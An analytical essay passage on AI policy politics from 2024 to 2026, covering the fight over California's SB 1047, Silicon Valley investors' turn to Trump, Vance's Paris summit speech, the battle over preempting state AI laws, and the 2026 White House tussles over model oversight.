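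A16z and the startup accelerator Y Combinator campaigned against the bill on behalf of startups. Few startups could spend $100 million on training one model, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Guide to SB 1047*. He called the bill "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". The startups had a better argument about open models. Many of them build on models that Meta and others let anyone download, and they feared the bill would stop those companies from releasing new ones.

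The bill's treatment of modified copies explains that fear. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, not those running on other people's computers. But the developer also had to take reasonable care, before release, that modified copies would not cause critical harm. Someone else became the responsible developer only by retraining the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less. Meta might therefore have had to answer in court for a stranger's changes, and lawyers could not say in advance what a judge would consider reasonable care. Supporters could reply that a company should think about misuse before a release it cannot reverse.

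### Who opposed the bill

Many others opposed the bill besides venture capitalists and e/acc accounts. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) noted that Google, Meta and OpenAI objected. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the risks the bill addressed and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, called it well-intentioned but ill informed, and Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two Democrats who represent parts of Silicon Valley in Congress, also opposed it.

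Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, as did the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. After Wiener accepted some of its amendments, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk wrote in August that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. Musk owned an AI company, xAI, and spent more than $250 million that year to help elect Trump, far more than Andreessen and Horowitz.

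These alliances are hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim that large AI companies want regulation because it shuts out smaller rivals. Google, Meta and OpenAI could easily have afforded audits and safety plans, but they opposed the bill. They may have preferred weaker federal rules, or none. Musk's position also shows that someone could support both Trump and AI regulation.

Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins. The state Senate approved an early version 32 to 1 in May, and the Assembly approved an amended version in August. Senator Scott Wiener's office reported the Assembly vote as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, but the official record gives 48 to 16. The Senate then accepted the changes 30 to 9.

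Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a model's size and cost were poor measures of its danger. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so a law that covered only the largest could create "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to large systems even when they did basic tasks, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings or with sensitive data.

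Accelerationists got the veto they wanted from Newsom, though he rejected much of their reasoning. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and noted that he had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous month. He also mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation, and began by saying that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Those companies and Pelosi probably influenced him, as a Democrat with national ambitions, more than anything on Twitter did.

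Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Wiener had a point, although a rule can have both faults if it misses dangerous small models and burdens harmless large ones. Newsom offered no better threshold. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he instead asked outside experts to help the state design safeguards. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill and whose startup, World Labs, had funding from a16z.

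### The election and the appointments

Trump won on 5 November, and some technology executives welcomed the result in language close to e/acc's. Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, used the phrase "effective accelerationism" in a post about it. TechCentral reported that after Trump's first victory in 2016, Pincus had asked whether this was how people felt when they realised that Hitler could take power. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, looked forward to "removing unnecessary red tape and over-regulation", though any executive who wants fewer rules could have said this, and it is a stretch to call it e/acc. Business Insider noted that Levie had earlier described Harris as pro-business.

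Nearly 80 per cent of San Francisco's voters and about 70 per cent of those in the two main Silicon Valley counties chose Harris, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Silicon Valley protested Trump in 2016* (2024). These figures cover all voters, not only those in technology, but they suggest that the investors had moved far from their neighbours politically, and probably from many of their employees.

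In December Trump named David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host who had raised money for him, White House "czar" for AI and crypto. Later that month he made Sriram Krishnan, until recently a partner at a16z, a senior adviser on AI. In July, the day after the a16z podcast, Sacks had posted a list of 17 Trump supporters from technology and finance with the message "Come on in, the water's warm". The list included Andreessen, Horowitz, Musk and several crypto investors.

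Krishnan's appointment set off a quarrel among Trump's supporters. Krishnan, who was born in India, had called for an end to the per-country limits on green cards, which grant permanent residence. The far-right activist Laura Loomer attacked him for it, and others joined in, some with abuse aimed at Indians in general. Musk defended the visas that technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, while Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, wanted them abolished. Trump sided with Musk and kept Krishnan. Brady (2026) still mentioned the dispute in *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*, when Krishnan announced his departure a year and a half later.

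In July, Andreessen and Horowitz had asked for more skilled immigration, so a quarrel with the nationalists was likely. Investors and nationalists could agree on repealing Biden's AI order, but they disagreed about who should build AI. E/acc wants talent and capital to go wherever they are most productive, so it has no obvious reason to favour American workers.

### Ideas or interests

One explanation for the investors' turn to politics is that e/acc's ideas persuaded them. Another is that e/acc gave a flattering name to interests they already had. Disconnect's *Silicon Valley's dangerous plan for a second Trump term*, by a critic of the industry, treats the Little Tech Agenda as a more direct sequel to the Techno-Optimist Manifesto, which certainly borrowed from e/acc. But the critic also thinks both documents were meant to keep regulators away, which supports the second explanation.

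The spending fits the second explanation better. Most of the investors' political money went to crypto causes, and Andreessen said that a tax had decided the matter for him. If e/acc had motivated them, AI should have dominated both their spending and their complaints. Horowitz's promised donation to Harris also looks more like a business maintaining relations with both parties than devotion to a cause.

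Interests do not fully explain which candidate investors backed. More than a hundred venture capitalists, including Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla, signed up to "VCs for Kamala" that summer, although they faced the same proposed tax and many of them also owned shares in AI companies. Andreessen's beliefs about government and growth probably helped lead him to support Trump, but he had published most of them before e/acc existed. E/acc may have made him bolder by showing that young engineers would applaud, which would be a real contribution but a much smaller one than changing his mind.

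No filing or press report from 2024 appears to document e/acc's founders advising a campaign or meeting an official. Their clearest link to Trump was Andreessen, who had named two of them as patron saints. In a Hoover Institution interview, host Peter Robinson said that Andreessen had spent half his time since the election at Trump's Florida estate, Mar-a-Lago, advising him. Andreessen could have passed on the founders' ideas there, but nobody has published evidence that he did.

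## AI policy changes direction in Paris and Washington, 2025, and is tested in 2026

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed a replacement three days later. The new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took up barely two pages in the Federal Register and imposed no duties on AI companies. In it, Trump set a federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and wrote that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

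The order also required David Sacks, the new AI and crypto adviser, and the president's advisers on science and national security to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or withdraw whatever conflicted with the new policy. The advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. Until they finished it, the administration's fullest statement of what it wanted was a speech Vice President JD Vance gave in Paris.

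### The Paris summit

Britain had hosted the first international AI summit, on the dangers of the most capable models, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

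France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, while Britain had limited its earlier summit to 100 people. Attendees discussed investment, culture, jobs, the environment and access to AI in poorer countries. Gulf Times reported that the first day ended with a DJ and the words "let's innovate" booming from the loudspeakers.

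CSIS exaggerated slightly when it wrote that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, has a short paragraph on "Trust and Safety" that praises the earlier summits and their voluntary commitments. It does not mention catastrophe or loss of control. A week earlier, about a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio had published the first International AI Safety Report, which covers both, but people discussed it mainly at side events.

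### What Vance argued

Vance opened by telling the other leaders that he was there "to talk about AI opportunity," not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He then made four points.

His first point was that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard". He promised companies would build the most powerful systems in the United States, with American chips, and invited other countries to become partners. He also warned them against buying from authoritarian governments, comparing cheap AI to the subsidised cameras and 5G equipment those governments had already exported. He said the United States would protect its AI and chips from theft and "close pathways to adversaries" who wanted the same abilities.

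Vance's second point was that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He complained about two European laws, the Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and the GDPR, which governs personal data. He said that small firms had to pay endless legal costs to comply with the GDPR, and that some blocked European users instead. He also said that the people demanding AI rules most aggressively were very often those who already led the market, so when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whom it would benefit. He promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech and all other developers".

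This was Marc Andreessen's argument about bootleggers, and "little tech" was his firm's phrase. Checking who gains from a rule is sensible, but Vance's description of the industry was out of date. Google, Meta and OpenAI had fought California's safety bill the previous summer, and many participants in Paris were pressing the EU to soften its rules.

Third, Vance said that American AI must be free of ideological bias and never become a tool of censorship. He recalled an image generator that had drawn George Washington as black. He did not explain how a government could guarantee unbiased AI without regulating its output.

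His last point concerned workers. He said AI "will never replace human beings" and would bring higher wages and better benefits. Unions and employers would have to cooperate, he said, and American workers would have "a seat at the table" in major policy decisions. He named no policy to bring this about. Jeni Tennison, who runs the nonprofit Connected by Data, called the speech "confused" in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. She said he had championed competition and the voice of workers, "the very things regulation is needed for".

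In a passage about energy, Vance delivered the line that people remembered: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories.

### Refusals and objections

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the final statement. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*.

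The Americans reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A British spokesperson instead said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided hard questions about national security. Tennison wondered whether Britain was trying to stay on Trump's good side. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is consistent with either explanation. The statement was not binding and contained little about safety, so refusing to sign it was little evidence of opposition to safety.

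Some safety campaigners opposed the statement too. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told Davies (2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*) that the statement was a step backwards. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that it neglected both existing harms, such as those from biased systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. But the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* welcomed the move away from existential threats towards human rights and work. Critics of the summit therefore disagreed about what it should have discussed.

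Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a company statement. He predicted that AI systems would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. His first demand, which Vance shared, was that democracies stay ahead of authoritarian countries and pay more attention to who gets advanced chips. He also wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety plans, to measure whether models could act dangerously on their own or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and to track AI's effect on jobs.

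### Other reasons for the change of mood

European leaders had their own reasons to stop talking about the dangers of AI. *The 15 days that upended Macron's vision for European AI* (2025), Kritik Bakis' reprint of a Politico Europe article, describes how two announcements in late January changed French plans. On 21 January Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure, and people in Paris despaired of raising that much. Within days the Chinese startup DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a chatbot that it said had cost far less than its American rivals. This suggested that Europe might catch up without Stargate's money, but also that China was closer to the lead than most people had assumed. France had planned a summit around sustainability and inclusion, but it became, in one European official's words, "a Cannes festival" for startups.

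President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris AI summit to raise money. He announced about €109 billion of private investment in France, including a data centre that the United Arab Emirates had agreed to finance. He promoted France's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", in contrast to Trump's "drill, baby, drill", and promised that Europe would simplify its rules and "resynchronise with the rest of the world". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, added €50 billion of public money to €150 billion that companies had pledged. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reviewed these speeches and described competition as the new "North Star" for policymakers.

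European leaders had been worrying about the continent's economy for much longer, and Macron and von der Leyen did not need American accelerationists to persuade them that it was falling behind. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's weak competitiveness. The AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment* lists that report among the sources of Europe's new industrial policy. GZERO Media traces France's turn towards lighter rules to late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. France wanted to protect Mistral, its leading AI company. Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw legitimate concerns behind the EU's retreat but asked whether it would damage Europe's credibility as a defender of digital rights.

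### The vote on state AI laws

With Biden's order gone, most new American AI rules came from the states, whose legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025. Technology investors wanted preemption, a federal law that would override state laws. They argued that a startup cannot follow fifty sets of rules, and that a large state such as California in effect legislates for the whole country.

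In May, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to Trump's budget bill, which passed the House by one vote. In the Senate, a budget bill needs only a simple majority, but its provisions have to concern money. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving certain federal broadband funds.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected. In 2024 her state had passed a law to stop AI companies from copying musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban with exceptions for such laws and for child safety, but the exceptions applied only if a law did not burden AI too heavily. She soon abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests, because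 by then the ban had clearly lost and its supporters, including Cruz, voted to remove it too.

Conservatives had several reasons to oppose preemption. Many believe that states should govern themselves, and seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the ban. Congress was also offering nothing in place of the state laws, so many subjects would have had no rules at all. Republicans had come to distrust that arrangement because of their experience with social media. Since 1996 federal law has protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and many conservatives blame that law for harm to children and for the power of companies they accuse of censoring them. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Steve Bannon both opposed giving AI companies similar protection. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, had voted for the House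 bill and said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it. She thought it reckless to stop states from regulating AI for ten years when nobody knew what it would be able to do.

The investors had persuaded the White House but not their own party. Those who distrusted Silicon Valley on AI policy included the nationalists who had attacked Sriram Krishnan over immigration.

### The AI Action Plan

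The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Krishnan played a central part in it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). The plan contains more than 90 recommendations in three groups: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership abroad.

Accelerationists found much to like. The administration would find and remove federal rules that hindered AI, speed up permits for data centres and power plants, and encourage open models. It would also consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to send federal AI money, a milder form of the pressure the Senate had just rejected.

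The plan also included recommendations similar to those of AI safety advocates. It called for the government to fund research into how AI systems reach their decisions and how to control them, test the leading models for national security risks, and require laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers. Anthropic publicly praised the plan, as Amodei later pointed out when defending his company against the charge that it was hostile to Trump.

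The same day, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. He was addressing the problem Vance had left open in Paris. The government would not regulate the opinions of AI models in general, but it would refuse to buy models it considered biased.

### Leading the Future and the December order

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, which presented itself as a defender of startups, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future. This group of super PACs had more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light AI regulation. It copied Fairshake, the crypto fund that Andreessen Horowitz had financed in 2024. Its first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

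States kept passing AI laws. On 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In the autumn Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and failed again.

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also required the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of these laws, and states on the list could lose some broadband funding. Trump asked Sacks and others to draft a federal law that would override the state laws except those on child safety, a concession to conservatives like Blackburn. Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, so the order's immediate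 effect was to threaten states with lawsuits and lost money.

### How close this came to e/acc

Neither Vance's speech nor the Action Plan mentions e/acc, its founders or techno-capital, but several of their claims match the movement's. Vance and the founders both thought that caution was the greater danger, that safety rules tend to serve powerful companies, and that progress depends on producing much more energy. The Action Plan's support for open models matches Guillaume Verdon's hope that many competing developers would prevent any one from dominating.

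But all these views predate e/acc. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised the speech as a case for "permissionless innovation", a phrase libertarian technology writers had used for more than a decade. The industry did try to shape the speech. According to the newsletter From the New World, several people in industry had asked beforehand what the speech should contain, and Vance "exceeded all expectations". This account does not show which suggestions reached him.

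Vance and e/acc differed more than they agreed. E/acc's founders had no particular loyalty to biological life and expected machines to inherit the future, while Vance promised that AI would never replace human beings. The founders also wanted talent to move freely, but Vance combined support for AI with a "worker first approach to immigration". In March 2025 he spoke at Andreessen Horowitz's American Dynamism Summit, where he greeted the firm's founders by their first names, according to Roll Call's *JD Vance Speaks at the American Dynamism Summit in Washington* (2025). He told the investors there that cheap foreign labour was a crutch that discouraged companies from innovating.

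The administration also gave the state a role that the founders wanted to leave to markets. Trump's officials decided which countries could buy advanced chips, and the Action Plan recommended tighter controls, including ways to check each chip's location. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip to China if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Owning part of one chipmaker and collecting a share of another's sales is industrial policy, even if the government applies few rules to AI models.

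Rivalry with China is a more ambiguous case. Verdon also cites China as a reason not to slow down, but the aim in e/acc's founding documents is to accelerate civilisation as a whole. Vance wanted to accelerate the United States and was willing to slow other countries down.

### The policy under pressure in 2026

Sacks left the White House after about a year, but Trump still listened to him. According to Basu's *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (2026), Sacks now co-chairs the president's science council, and Andreessen is a member.

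In May Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, alarmed the White House, and officials considered a 90-day review of powerful models before release. Sacks and industry leaders objected, and the order that Trump signed in June made vetting voluntary. But PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that the administration then put export controls on Anthropic's newest models and pressed OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the result "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". Officials partly lifted the controls in late June, after restricting AI more directly than Biden had for a few weeks.

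By September Trump was calling fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, had attracted wide attention with his warnings, and Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Officials also began attacking effective altruism, e/acc's original opponent. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

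In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". It has 120 days to reconcile officials who want some oversight, such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, with those who share Sacks's suspicion of oversight. Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, is a co-chair. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had already reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under the voluntary system.

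Sacks has also endorsed a midterm campaign of more than $100 million to punish candidates who want tougher regulation. Those candidates are probably closer to public opinion than he is. In a Politico poll that Forlini cited, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.
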